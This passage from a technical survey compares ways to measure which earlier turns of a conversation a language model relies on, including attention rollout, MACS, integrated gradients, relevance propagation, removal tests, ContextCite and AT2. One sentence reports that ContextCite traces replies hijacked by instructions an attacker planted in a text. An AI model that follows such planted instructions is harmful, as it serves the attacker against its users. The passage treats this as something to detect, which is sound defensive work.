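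Other attention weights might also have produced the same output. If two tokens have identical value vectors, a head can move weight from one to the other without changing its output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) prove a more general result in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, which is that once a text has more tokens than a head's value vectors have entries (64 in BERT), some of those vectors are combinations of others, and infinitely many sets of weights give the same output. They suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. When they did this for BERT, the peak on [SEP] in the middle layers disappeared. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof largely ignores the size of the key vectors, which restricts the weights a head can produce. But it accepts that redundant vectors become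 more likely as a text gets longer, and its remedy is a redesigned encoder, which doesn't help anyone studying an existing model.

### Upper layers, rollout and flow

In an upper layer, the vector at the position of "steak" already contains information from other words, so a weight on that position is not a weight on "steak" alone. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much of each vector in BERT came from the word at its own position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, another word was the largest contributor for 30% of tokens. A linear transformation could still identify 93% of tokens from the last layer's vectors. But because most of a vector's content comes from other positions, an upper-layer weight on turn 6 could partly reflect the model's use of turn 1.

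Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, try to trace the weights back to the input words. Their first method, attention rollout, averages the heads in each layer and then mixes the resulting table *W* with an identity matrix *I*:

*A* = 0.5*W* + 0.5*I*

The identity matrix represents the residual connection, which adds each position's update to its old vector. Multiplying the tables of successive layers sums all the paths from an input word to the final position, with each path counted as the product of the weights along it.

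Take a model with two layers and invented weights. In layer 1, the position of "steak" gives 0.6 to "meat" and 0.4 to itself, while the last position gives 0.2 to "steak" and 0.8 to itself. In layer 2, the last position gives 0.1 to "meat", 0.8 to "steak" and 0.1 to itself. Mixing in the identity matrix turns the layer 2 weights into 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55, and it leaves "steak" with 0.3 on "meat" in layer 1. The rollout score of "meat" is then

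0.05 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.17

The first term is the direct path, and the second is the path through "steak". "Steak" scores about 0.34, which is twice the score for "meat", whereas its raw weight is eight times that of "meat".

The second method, attention flow, treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could flow from a word to the final position. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, "meat" gets 0.05 directly and 0.3 through "steak", for a total of 0.35, and "steak" gets 0.5. These scores don't sum to 1, because the method computes each word's maximum separately. The computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, compared with the square for rollout. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a rival method, rejects flow as too computationally demanding for large language models.

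Both methods assume that information moves in proportion to attention weights, or at least within limits set by them. They ignore the lengths of the value vectors and the feed-forward network in each layer. They also treat all heads as equal and the residual connection as exactly half of the result. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore describes rollout as a measure of propagation through attention, not of how the model's vectors change.

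Abnar and Zuidema originally tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each input word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded the effect. Rollout and flow had average rank correlations of 0.71 and 0.70 with these effects, compared with 0.29 for final-layer attention. On a sentiment task with a version of BERT, however, all three correlated poorly with gradients, at 0.13 for rollout, 0.14 for flow and 0.09 for attention.

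These models could read in both directions. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in a left-to-right model, rollout and flow will favour early tokens. Rollout does this because the first token can attend only to itself, so any share of attention that reaches it stays there. Even if every head spread its weight evenly over the available tokens, rollout would concentrate on the first token as layers were added. Abnar and Zuidema recommend correcting for the number of tokens each position can see. Without that correction, rollout might rank turn 1 of the grill conversation highest just because it comes first.

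### Consistency of maximal attention

Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, drop the idea of tracing every path. Their method, MACS, looks for input tokens that receive strong attention directly from the predicting position in layer after layer. In each layer it takes the highest weight that any head gives the token, and adds a floor so that one weak layer can't wipe out the score:

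layer score = 0.8 × highest weight + 0.2

MACS then multiplies the layer scores together. In a four-layer model, a token with a highest weight of 0.5 in every layer scores 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. A token with a highest weight of 0.9 in one layer and 0 in the others scores 0.92 × 0.2³, or about 0.007. When the reply already has several tokens, MACS also spreads the attention on those tokens evenly over the input, although leaving out this step made almost no difference in the tests.

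Lan and colleagues had Llama 3.1-8B answer 350 questions about short passages and checked whether each method ranked the words of the correct answer highest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, MACS scored 0.601, rollout 0.147 and random scores 0.113. AttnLRP, which works backwards from the output and needs more computation, scored 0.565. Replacing the maximum over heads with the mean lowered MACS to 0.570. These scores are on the high side because they use the best moment during each response, and the test measures something closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. But MACS also scored close to AttnLRP and far above rollout when the researchers masked high-scoring and low-scoring tokens and compared how much the output changed.

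MACS can underrate early turns in a dialogue. If the model copies the fact about A's diet into the position of "steak" in the lower layers and reads it from there, turn 1 may get little direct attention in the higher layers, and MACS will score it low. Rollout is at least designed to trace that route. MACS is probably the better choice for finding a passage that the model looks up directly, but a low score for an early turn is weak evidence that the model didn't use it.

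### Which current models allow the reading

Researchers can't read the attention weights of closed models, because the companies that run them return only text and sometimes probabilities. Researchers can run open-weight models on their own machines, but many recent ones no longer compute a weight for every earlier token in every layer. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counted designs among 101 models in September 2026 and found 27 that mix full attention with sliding windows, 15 with linear-attention layers, 7 with the related Mamba or mLSTM layers and 6 with DeepSeek's sparse attention. Some models are in more than one group. The table shows what researchers can still read for a turn several thousand tokens back.

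| Design | Example | Layers with weights for the early turn |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | Llama 3.1-8B | All |
| Sliding window in most layers | MiMo-V2.5 | 9 of 48 |
| Sparse attention | Tencent Hy4 | Up to 78 of 78, if selected |
| Linear attention in most layers | Qwen3.8-27B | 16 of 64 |
| Linear and sparse attention | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Up to 24 of 93, if selected |

In a sliding-window layer, each token can attend only to the most recent tokens, 128 of them in MiMo-V2.5. Turns outside that window get zero weight in these layers, so averaging over all 48 layers divides the weight they get from the 9 global layers by more than five. It is better to average only the global layers. Information from older turns can still reach a token through the sliding-window layers, moving up to one window per layer, but no single layer's attention weights will show this.

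In DeepSeek's sparse attention, a small component called an indexer first picks the tokens that the main heads may attend to, up to 2,048 in Kimi K3.1 Pro. A chat within that limit loses no tokens. In a longer one, a zero weight may mean only that the indexer left the token out, so researchers should save the indexer's selections along with the weights. Some models, including Hy4, reuse one selection across several layers, so zeros in those layers are not independent evidence that a turn was unimportant.

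Linear attention changes more, because it stores no separate entry for each token. *HydraHead* (2026) gives the basic version, in which a layer keeps one matrix *S* of fixed size and updates it with every token:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ + *k*ₜ*v*ₜᵀ

output = *S*ₜᵀ*q*ₜ

Ordinary extraction returns no attention weights for linear attention layers, but each earlier value *v*ⱼ enters the output multiplied by *k*ⱼ · *q*ₜ, which could serve as a substitute. These products can be negative and needn't sum to 1 because, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) points out, linear attention lacks softmax's normalisation over the earlier tokens. The versions in current models also fade and overwrite stored information, so a token's share depends on everything that came after it.

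The remaining softmax layers do the looking up, but reading them alone doesn't show how the model selects what to look up. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight pairs such as "mango=wood" and asked for the value of one word. A softmax layer found the right entry, but the linear-attention layers just before it determined which entry it looked for. When the researchers replaced those layers' output with their output from a prompt about a different word, the model gave that other word's value in 99% of cases.

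Removing the same linear layers cut the softmax layer's attention to the correct entry from 0.83 to 0.06. The model still answered every question correctly because later softmax layers compensated, but its preference for the right answer fell by half. Anyone looking only at that layer's attention weights would have concluded that the model had stopped using the entry.

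## Computing salience from gradients

Unlike attention weights, gradients start from a chosen target and work backwards, so they can separate the evidence for "eat meat" from the evidence for "like crowds". Each token enters the model as an embedding, the vector that represents it before any layer has processed it. The gradient at a token is the change in the target's log-probability per small change in each entry of that embedding. If *x* is the embedding of "meat" in turn 1, *s* is the log-probability of the reply and *δ* is a tiny change to *x*, then

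change in *s* ≈ *g* · *δ*, where *g* = ∂*s* / ∂*x*

Backpropagation, the procedure also used to train models, computes *g* for every token of the conversation in one backward pass. To contrast two replies, the researcher runs the dialogue once with each reply and subtracts one gradient from the other at each dialogue token.

A small change to a word's embedding usually produces a vector that matches no word, since the vocabulary has nothing between, say, "meat" and "fish". The gradient therefore describes how the model behaves on inputs very close to the actual conversation, whereas reliance depends on what happens when a whole turn is missing or different. The methods below differ mainly in how they try to estimate the effect of these larger changes.

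### Gradient norm and gradient times input

An embedding has hundreds or thousands of entries, and so does its gradient. There are two simple ways to turn them into one score:

gradient norm = √(*g*₁² + *g*₂² + … + *g*ₙ²)

gradient times input = *g*₁*x*₁ + *g*₂*x*₂ + … + *g*ₙ*x*ₙ

The norm measures how sensitive the target is to the token. It needs no baseline and is never negative. Gradient times input estimates how much the target would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming that the slope stays the same all the way. It therefore has a hidden baseline of all zeros, as Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, and it can be positive or negative. Here are both scores for two tokens of the grill conversation, with invented two-entry embeddings and the preference for "eat meat" over "like crowds" as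 the target:

| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Norm | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "meat" (turn 1) | (2, 1) | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| "come" (turn 4) | (1, 2) | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The norms are equal even though "meat" supports the correct reply and "come" supports the wrong one. "Come" may do so because an invitation to a party makes a remark about crowds more likely.

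A negative score means that, compared with the baseline, the token makes the target less probable. With a contrast, it means that the token favours the foil. It does not mean that the model ignored the token. Negative scores are particularly useful when a model has made a mistake, because they can point to a turn that counted against the wrong reply but was outweighed. If the assistant recommends lilies to a cat owner, a negative score on "cat" would suggest that the remark made the recommendation less probable, but not by enough to prevent it. Taking a norm discards the sign, so with any method that first produces one score per embedding entry, it is better to sum the entries.

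Gradient times input can give badly wrong scores when the slope changes. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a unit that outputs nothing until its input exceeds 10, and then outputs the excess. At an input of 10.1, the output is 0.1, but the slope is 1, so gradient times input gives a score of 10.1.

### When the gradient is zero

The opposite problem occurs when a model already has more evidence than it needs. Suppose "meat" and "steak" supply amounts of evidence *a* and *b* for the correct reply, and the model's response cannot go above 1:

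*f*(*a*, *b*) = min(1, *a* + *b*), with *a* = *b* = 1

The evidence adds up to 2, well past the limit, so a small change to either token has no effect. The gradient, its norm and gradient times input are therefore all zero, although the response depends entirely on these two tokens. This is called saturation, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, attributes much of the noise in plain gradients of large language models to it.

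Integrated gradients avoids the problem by averaging the slope over a whole path. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), who introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a baseline *x*′ and move in a straight line to the actual input *x*:

score of entry *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

In the example, the baseline is *a* = *b* = 0. At point *α* on the path, each token supplies *α*, for a total of 2*α*. The slope is 1 until *α* reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so its average is 0.5. Each token scores (1 − 0) × 0.5 = 0.5.

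The two scores sum to 1, which is exactly the difference between the response to the input and the response to the baseline. This property is called completeness:

sum of all scores = *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′)

Completeness gives the scores a unit, so a score of 0.5 here is half of the change from the baseline. A gradient norm of 0.5 can't be read this way.

Removing either token alone would not change the output, since *f*(1, 0) is also 1. Integrated gradients can therefore find redundant evidence that removing one word at a time would miss. But a score of 0.5 for "meat" is the word's share of an effect that the two words produce together, not the model's reliance on that word.

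Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. For example, if *F* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives the first input a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, although setting either to zero would reduce *F* to zero. Another method, which averages over every order of adding the inputs, gives each 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other "seems somewhat subjective". They prove that, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. If a model's correct interpretation depends on both "stopped" and "meat", a low score for one of them may come from the method's rule for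 dividing the total.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the true value, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. Completeness also provides a way to check the approximation. With only five steps in the example, at *α* = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the slope is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest. Each token then scores 0.4, so the total is 0.8, which is 20% too low. Users can add steps until the total is close enough.

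### Choosing a baseline for a conversation

Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline that contains no signal and gives an output near zero. For text they recommend all-zero embeddings, which match no real word. They argue that training tends to leave unimportant words with short vectors, so a zero vector represents an unimportant word. In their translation experiment, they zeroed the embeddings of all words but kept the markers for the start and end of the text.

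In a dialogue, it makes sense to keep the chat template, the speaker labels and the reply unchanged in the baseline, and to zero only the words of the earlier turns. Any token that is the same in the baseline and the input scores zero, because *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ is zero. In the earlier invented example, the correct reply was 60 times as probable as the wrong one, a preference of 4.1 on the natural-log scale. If the preference is 0.5 with the words zeroed, the scores of the turns must sum to the difference, 3.6.

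The baseline can also be made of real words. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" If the question is about A's diet, the baseline could be the same conversation with "I've stopped buying records" as turn 1. If the tokens line up, only "eating" and "meat" can receive scores, and these scores add up to the change in preference that the replacement causes. That total is the model's reliance on the information in turn 1, for this replacement. Two ordinary runs of the model give the same total without gradients, so here integrated gradients adds only the division between the two words.

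Any single replacement brings its own associations, so a researcher can average the scores over several. According to *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024), the scores then sum to the output minus the mean output of the baselines. A real-word baseline also avoids feeding the model a row of zero vectors, which did not occur in its training, but the interpolated points between two real sentences are still not real text.

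### DeepLIFT and relevance propagation

DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, gets past saturation with a single backward pass. It runs the model on both the baseline and the input, and records how much each unit changed. On the way back, it replaces the slope of each unit with a ratio of changes:

multiplier = (change in the unit's output) / (change in the unit's input)

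The limit in the earlier example can come from a unit that computes *h* = max(0, 1 − *a* − *b*), followed by *f* = 1 − *h*. Between the baseline and the input, 1 − *a* − *b* falls from 1 to −1 while *h* falls from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 0.5. The minus signs in *h* and *f* cancel, so each token gets a score of 0.5, the same as with integrated gradients. The scores are signed and complete. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that this version of DeepLIFT amounts to integrated gradients applied one layer at a time.

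The ratio works for functions with one input. An attention head multiplies weights by values, and both change between the baseline and the input, so software must either add a rule for attention or use ordinary gradients there. Two implementations of DeepLIFT can therefore give different scores for the same transformer. Molnar and colleagues used DeepLIFT in their study of human dialogue.

Layer-wise relevance propagation needs no run on a baseline. It treats the output as a quantity of relevance and passes it back through the layers, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

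*R*ᵢ = sum over units *j* of (*z*ᵢⱼ / sum of all contributions to *j*) × *R*ⱼ

Here *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of input *i* to unit *j*, its value times its weight. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a unit with a relevance of 2, they receive relevance scores of 3 and −1. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by numbers close to zero. Apart from such adjustments, the scores sum to the output. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the original rules, without the constant, give the same scores as gradient times input up to a scaling factor. The method's advantage in transformers must therefore come from special rules for attention.

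You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compare two sets of such rules in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and passes all relevance through the value vectors. AttnLRP passes half through the value vectors and half through the attention weights, then traces the second half back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

You et al. also show that AttnLRP's rule for products depends on the order in which a program does its arithmetic. Suppose a program multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If it computes 2 × 3 first, splitting the result equally at each step gives the three inputs scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 3 × 4 first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives each input 8 in both cases. Sundararajan et al. had already found the same kind of dependence in DeepLIFT and in earlier relevance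 propagation. They regard it as a basic defect because two programs that always give the same answers should get the same explanation.

The methods also differ in how long they take to run. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) timed four of them on film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, using 16 steps for integrated gradients. Reading attention took 0.31 seconds per review in the same test.

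| Method | Baseline | Passes through the model | Seconds | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | None | One forward, one backward | 0.63 | No |
| Gradient times input | Zero, implicitly | One forward, one backward | 0.63 | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Chosen | One forward and one backward per step | 6.45 | Yes |
| DeepLIFT | Chosen | Two forward, one backward | 0.95 | Yes |
| Relevance propagation | None | One forward, one backward | Not timed | Yes |

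### Relevance propagation compared with leaving tokens out

Relevance propagation would be very useful if its scores matched the results of removal, because it needs only one backward pass while removal needs a separate run for every token. You and colleagues tested this on BERT models that they had trained to classify single sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset) and whole reviews (IMDB). They masked each token in turn, recorded the change in the model's output and correlated the changes with each method's scores:

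| Method | Sentences | Whole reviews |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

The simpler rules did better on sentences, and most of the gain came from the middle and later layers. You et al. attribute this to the softmax. When nothing in the text is relevant to a head, its attention may spread evenly by default, and AttnLRP then passes relevance through those weights as if they reflected something in the text. On whole reviews, neither version came close to matching removal. A conversation is probably more like a whole review than a single sentence, because it often repeats the same evidence in several turns.

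Low agreement with single removals is not always a fault, however. You et al. also removed tokens cumulatively, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up, and measured the gap between the effects. On whole reviews the gap was 6.75 for CP-LRP and 6.36 for AttnLRP, but only 3.14 for the ranking from single removals. When a review makes the same point five times, removing any one mention does little, so a ranking from single removals can miss all five. Such repetition does not explain the low agreement of integrated gradients, because its gap was −0.72. Removing its lowest-scoring tokens first had a larger effect than removing its highest-scoring ones first.

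CP-LRP is the better starting point of the two for estimating removal effects, but it holds the attention weights constant, so it misses any effect a word has by changing which tokens a head attends to. A speaker label might affect a reply this way, for example by directing a head to A's turns instead of B's, without supplying any of the content that the head copies. The study also covers only BERT, small linear-attention networks and classification, so its correlations may not carry over to a model that writes replies.

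### Combining attention with gradients

The length of a head's weighted value vector shows how much the head takes from a token, but not whether this helps the target. Gradients can supply the missing direction. Grad-ELLM, which Huang and Chan introduced in January 2026, scores token *i* in one layer as

score = max(0, *λ*ᵢ (*w* · *v*ᵢ))

where *v*ᵢ is the token's value vector, *w* is the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to the attention output, and *λ*ᵢ measures how well the token's key matches the query. The method rescales these matches from 0 to 1 instead of using the softmax weights, so that a few tokens don't take nearly everything. It then adds up the scores from several layers. It takes 0.32 seconds per review, about as long as reading attention. But the maximum with zero discards all negative scores, so "come" in the grill conversation would look as if it had no effect.

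Huang and Chan tested Grad-ELLM on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with five datasets of reviews, questions and open-ended writing. They blanked tokens at random, giving high-scoring tokens a higher chance of being blanked, and measured how far the model's next-word probabilities shifted. The expected share of blanked tokens was the same for every method. Grad-ELLM had the highest average score on both models, with 0.919 against 0.887 for DeepLIFT on Llama and 0.520 against 0.517 on Mistral. In the reverse test, which kept high-scoring tokens, no method was clearly best.

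Grad-ELLM's lead on Llama comes from one dataset of yes-or-no questions. Without it, Grad-ELLM averages 0.550, slightly below DeepLIFT at 0.552 and plain attention at 0.567. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers separately for each model and dataset based on performance on these same tests, which favours their method. Random scores averaged 0.779 on Llama, above attention's 0.768, so the test may not separate good scores from bad ones very well. Integrated gradients might have done better with more than 16 steps. Grad-ELLM makes attention depend on the target with little compute, but the evidence that it beats gradient times input or DeepLIFT is weak.

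*KnowMT-Bench* applies a different hybrid to actual dialogues, in which a model answers two to five related questions on medicine, finance or law. For each earlier token, it averages over all layers, all heads and the useful tokens of the last answer:

score = average of (attention weight × sign of the gradient with respect to that weight)

A token's score is positive if more attention to it would make the answer more probable, and negative if more attention would make the answer less probable. Tokens in the dialogue history scored an average of −0.0025 for Qwen2.5-7B and −0.0029 for Llama-3.1-8B. *KnowMT-Bench* concludes that the history acts like noise for the useful parts of the answer.

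These averages are larger than they look, because the attention weights in a row sum to 1 and the average for a history of 200 tokens therefore cannot fall below −0.005. But the formula keeps only the sign of each gradient, so a weight with a negligible negative effect counts as much as one with a large negative effect. If the first token of the text took half of the attention and its gradients were all slightly negative, that token alone would produce an average of −0.0025 over 200 tokens. Reporting the average without that token, or with the size of the gradients included, would show whether this happened.

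Other experiments in *KnowMT-Bench* support the narrower conclusion that a dialogue history can help or harm depending on what it contains. For 100 finance questions, the researchers replaced Qwen-2.5-7B's own earlier answers with answers that people had written from reliable evidence. The model's final answers were then more accurate than with its own history or with no history. In a separate test on GPT-4o, false statements related to the question harmed its answers far more than irrelevant ones. An average over all the tokens in the history hides this difference, so scores for individual turns would be more informative, especially if they separated the user's questions from the model's answers.

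### Software and large models

The Inseq toolkit computes most of these scores for language models. It builds on Captum, a general library for explaining PyTorch models. Huang and Chan used Inseq to compute the scores of the methods they compared with Grad-ELLM. Before trusting the output, a researcher should check which baseline the software uses and whether it sums the embedding entries or takes their norm.

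Gradients have a practical advantage over attention weights because fast implementations of attention can compute gradients with respect to the embeddings without building the full table of weights. Gradients also pass through linear-attention layers, which have no such table. But in a sparse-attention layer, a token that the indexer leaves out receives no gradient through that layer, even if a slight change would have made the indexer include it.

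The main limit is memory. A backward pass requires storing or recomputing the intermediate results of every layer for every token, and integrated gradients repeats this work at each step. Huang and Chan ran the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, so Huang and Chan compressed them to four bits each to fit the model onto an 80-gigabyte card. The resulting scores apply to the compressed model, which may not behave exactly like the original.

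## Checking a reading by removing parts of the conversation

Attention weights and gradients estimate what a model relies on while the conversation stays as it is. A removal test takes part of the conversation away and measures what changes, so it can confirm or contradict such an estimate. In the grill conversation, this means computing the preference for "eat meat" over "like crowds" with and without turn *k*, while the other turns and both replies stay exactly as they were:

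drop for turn *k* = preference with all turns − preference without turn *k*

A positive drop means the turn supported the correct reply, and a negative drop means it favoured the wrong one. Testing every turn takes eight runs for each reply, one with the full conversation and one for each missing turn. The test needs no gradients, so it works on any model that reports the probability of a given text. Psychologists can run a version of it on people by hiding a turn from them.

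Researchers check a ranking of turns from attention or gradients by removing the highest-ranked turns. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use the "top-*k* log-probability drop", which is how far the log-probability of the reply falls when the *k* highest-scoring parts of the context are removed. If removing the top two turns lowers the log-probability no more than removing two random turns, the ranking fails the test.

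### Deletion, placeholders and blocked attention

There are several ways to take out a turn, and they can give different results.

| Method | What happens to the turn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Its words and speaker label disappear | The turns around it may no longer fit together |
| Placeholder | Neutral text takes the place of its words | The model may react to the placeholder |
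| Blocked attention | Its words stay, but later tokens can't attend to them | Requires access to the inside of the model |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the tokens. This is the simplest method, but it can leave one person speaking twice in a row. Without turn 4, A says "Since January" and then, with nothing to prompt it, "What's on the grill?" Some chat templates don't allow consecutive turns from the same speaker.

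Replacing a removed turn with a placeholder keeps the speakers alternating. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replaced an assistant's earlier replies with the words "Response provided" and added a system prompt to explain what this meant. The explanation was needed because the model also reads the placeholder, which is a weakness of the method. In another experiment, they replaced GPT-5.2's earlier turns with unrelated passages, and one of its new replies apologised that "something clearly went wrong in my earlier replies". Some of the change in that reply came from the inserted passages rather than the removal of the original turns.

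Blocking attention adds no new words and keeps every token at its original position. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* uses this method, with a mask that hides the removed tokens in every layer and head. The mask has to apply to all later tokens, because if it applied only to the reply, turns 2 to 7 could still pass on what they had taken from turn 1. It also makes sense to leave the first token of the text visible, because it often draws a lot of attention and hiding it could disturb the model for reasons unrelated to A's diet.

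Deletion is usually good enough for a first test. A large drop is worth checking by replacing the deleted text with something of similar length, such as "I've stopped buying records". If only deletion produces the drop, the cause may be that "Since when?" in turn 2 no longer has anything to respond to.

### When two turns contain the same fact

Suppose that A's answer in turn 3 is "I've been vegetarian since January". The conversation now gives the reason for A's plan twice. With invented numbers, the log-odds of the correct reply against the wrong one might be:

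| Conversation | Log-odds | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| All turns | 3.0 | |
| Without turn 1 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Without turn 3 | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Without both | 0.4 | 2.6 |

With the full conversation, the correct reply is about 20 times as probable as the wrong one. Removing only turn 1 lowers this ratio to 16, and removing only turn 3 lowers it to 15, so each turn looks unimportant. Removing both lowers it to 1.5. On a natural log scale, the two single drops add up to 0.5 of the total drop of 2.6, and the remaining 2.1 appears only when both turns are removed.

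Removing one turn at a time correctly shows that the model can do without turn 1 or turn 3 when the other remains. But this test can make a good reading look bad. If removing turn 6 alone causes a drop of 0.5, the test ranks turn 6 above turns 1 and 3, and counts against any attention score that ranks those two first.

The opposite can also happen. If B had asked "Do you eat meat?" and A had answered "Not any more", removing either turn would lose the fact that A no longer eats meat. Each removal would cause a drop close to the full effect, so the two drops would add up to about twice the drop from removing both turns.

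The obvious solution is to remove turns in groups. This is manageable for seven turns, which make 21 pairs and 127 groups of any size, but forty turns make 780 pairs and about a trillion groups. A researcher who knows which turns repeat a fact can remove just those, but repetition is easy to miss when it is only implied, as with the steak and the plan to eat beforehand.

Another option is to give each turn its average drop over every order of removal. Removing turn 1 causes a drop of 0.2 if it is removed first and 2.3 if turn 3 is already gone, which averages to 1.25. Turn 3 averages 1.35, and the two add up to the joint drop of 2.6. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. It avoids the wrong conclusion that neither turn matters, but it doesn't match the 0.2 drop from removing only turn 1 from the actual conversation.

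### Fitting a linear model to random removals

Cohen-Wang and colleagues avoid testing every group. Their method, ContextCite, removes many random selections and fits a simple formula to the results:

1. Split the context into parts. The researchers mostly used sentences, but turns would work too.
2. For each run, toss a coin for every part to decide whether it stays.
3. Record the probability *p* that the model gives to the original reply, and convert it to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, and a linear formula has no such limits.
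4. Find the weights that best predict these values:

prediction = *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v*ₖ is 1 if part *k* was kept and 0 if it was removed, and the weight *w*ₖ is the score of part *k*. The weights are fitted with LASSO, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement often depends on only a few sentences, even in a long context. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the reply's probability by at least a factor of two, and they often found few relevant sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, they fitted weights for 98 sentences with 32 runs, whereas removing one sentence at a time would have taken 98 runs.

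Two sentences were mainly responsible for the reply about Antarctica, and removing both had nearly the same effect as the two separate removals added together. A linear formula describes that situation well. It describes the two mentions of A's diet less well. Fitted to the four log-odds above without LASSO's penalty, it gives turn 1 a weight of 1.25 and turn 3 a weight of 1.35, the same as the Shapley values. Its predictions are then:

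| Conversation | Actual log-odds | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| All turns | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Without turn 1 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Without turn 3 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Without both | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Both turns now count as important, an improvement over removing them one at a time. But the formula is wrong by about 0.5 in every row. It predicts a drop of 1.25 for removing turn 1, while the real drop is 0.2. This error arises because the weight is an average over conversations in which about half of the other parts are missing.

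The usual way of evaluating such scores would not reveal this. Cohen-Wang and colleagues make several new random removals, add up the scores of the parts that remain after each one, and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the reply. The table's predictions are in the right order, so their correlation would be perfect. The single drops of 0.2 and 0.3 would also give a perfect correlation, even though they add up to 0.5 and the joint effect is 2.6. A good rank correlation is evidence of which turns matter more, but not of how much they matter.

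The researchers tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. With 32 runs, it matched or beat averaged attention, gradient norms and the removal of one sentence at a time. When an attacker had planted instructions in a text to take over the reply, ContextCite ranked them first in more than 95% of cases. This is easier than tracing a reply in most dialogues, because nothing else in the text supports what the attacker wants the model to write.

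### Learning to predict removals from attention

Thirty-two runs per reply is a lot if there are thousands of replies to explain. AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (April 2025), does the expensive work once for each model. It gives every attention head a coefficient *θ* and scores a turn as

score = sum over all heads of (*θ* × the head's attention to the turn, averaged over the reply's tokens)

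To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples and blocked attention to random tokens 32 times in each. They then adjusted the coefficients until the summed scores correlated as closely as possible with the log-odds of the reply. This takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes through the model. Scoring a new reply afterwards requires no removals and very little compute, so the method uses less compute overall than doing 32 removals per reply once there are more than about 2,000 replies to score.

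AT2 was about as accurate as a linear model fitted separately to each example with many removals. This held for Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a DeepSeek model that writes out its reasoning. Averaged attention did badly on Phi-3.5-mini, and AT2 consistently beat gradient norms. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned on single tokens also worked for sentences.

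That last result is promising for turn scores, but the tests used passages followed by questions, along with the model's own reasoning. It would be sensible to check AT2 against real removals in a few dialogues before relying on it for dialogue.

AT2 also has limits that more training would not remove. It adds up separate contributions, so it can't represent that either turn 1 or turn 3 is enough on its own. And like the attention weights it uses, it can't separate the evidence for "eat" from the evidence for "like".

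### Conversations unlike the training data

Every removal test asks a model to continue a conversation that never took place. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, object that the usual replacements for a missing word, such as zero vectors or random tokens, are unlike anything in the model's training. The change in output may then reflect how the model copes with strange input, not what the word contributed. They therefore call an explanation faithful only if it meets two conditions:

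- *Agreement*: the scores predict the effect of changing the input, within a stated tolerance.
- *Validity*: the model's training covered inputs with that kind of change.

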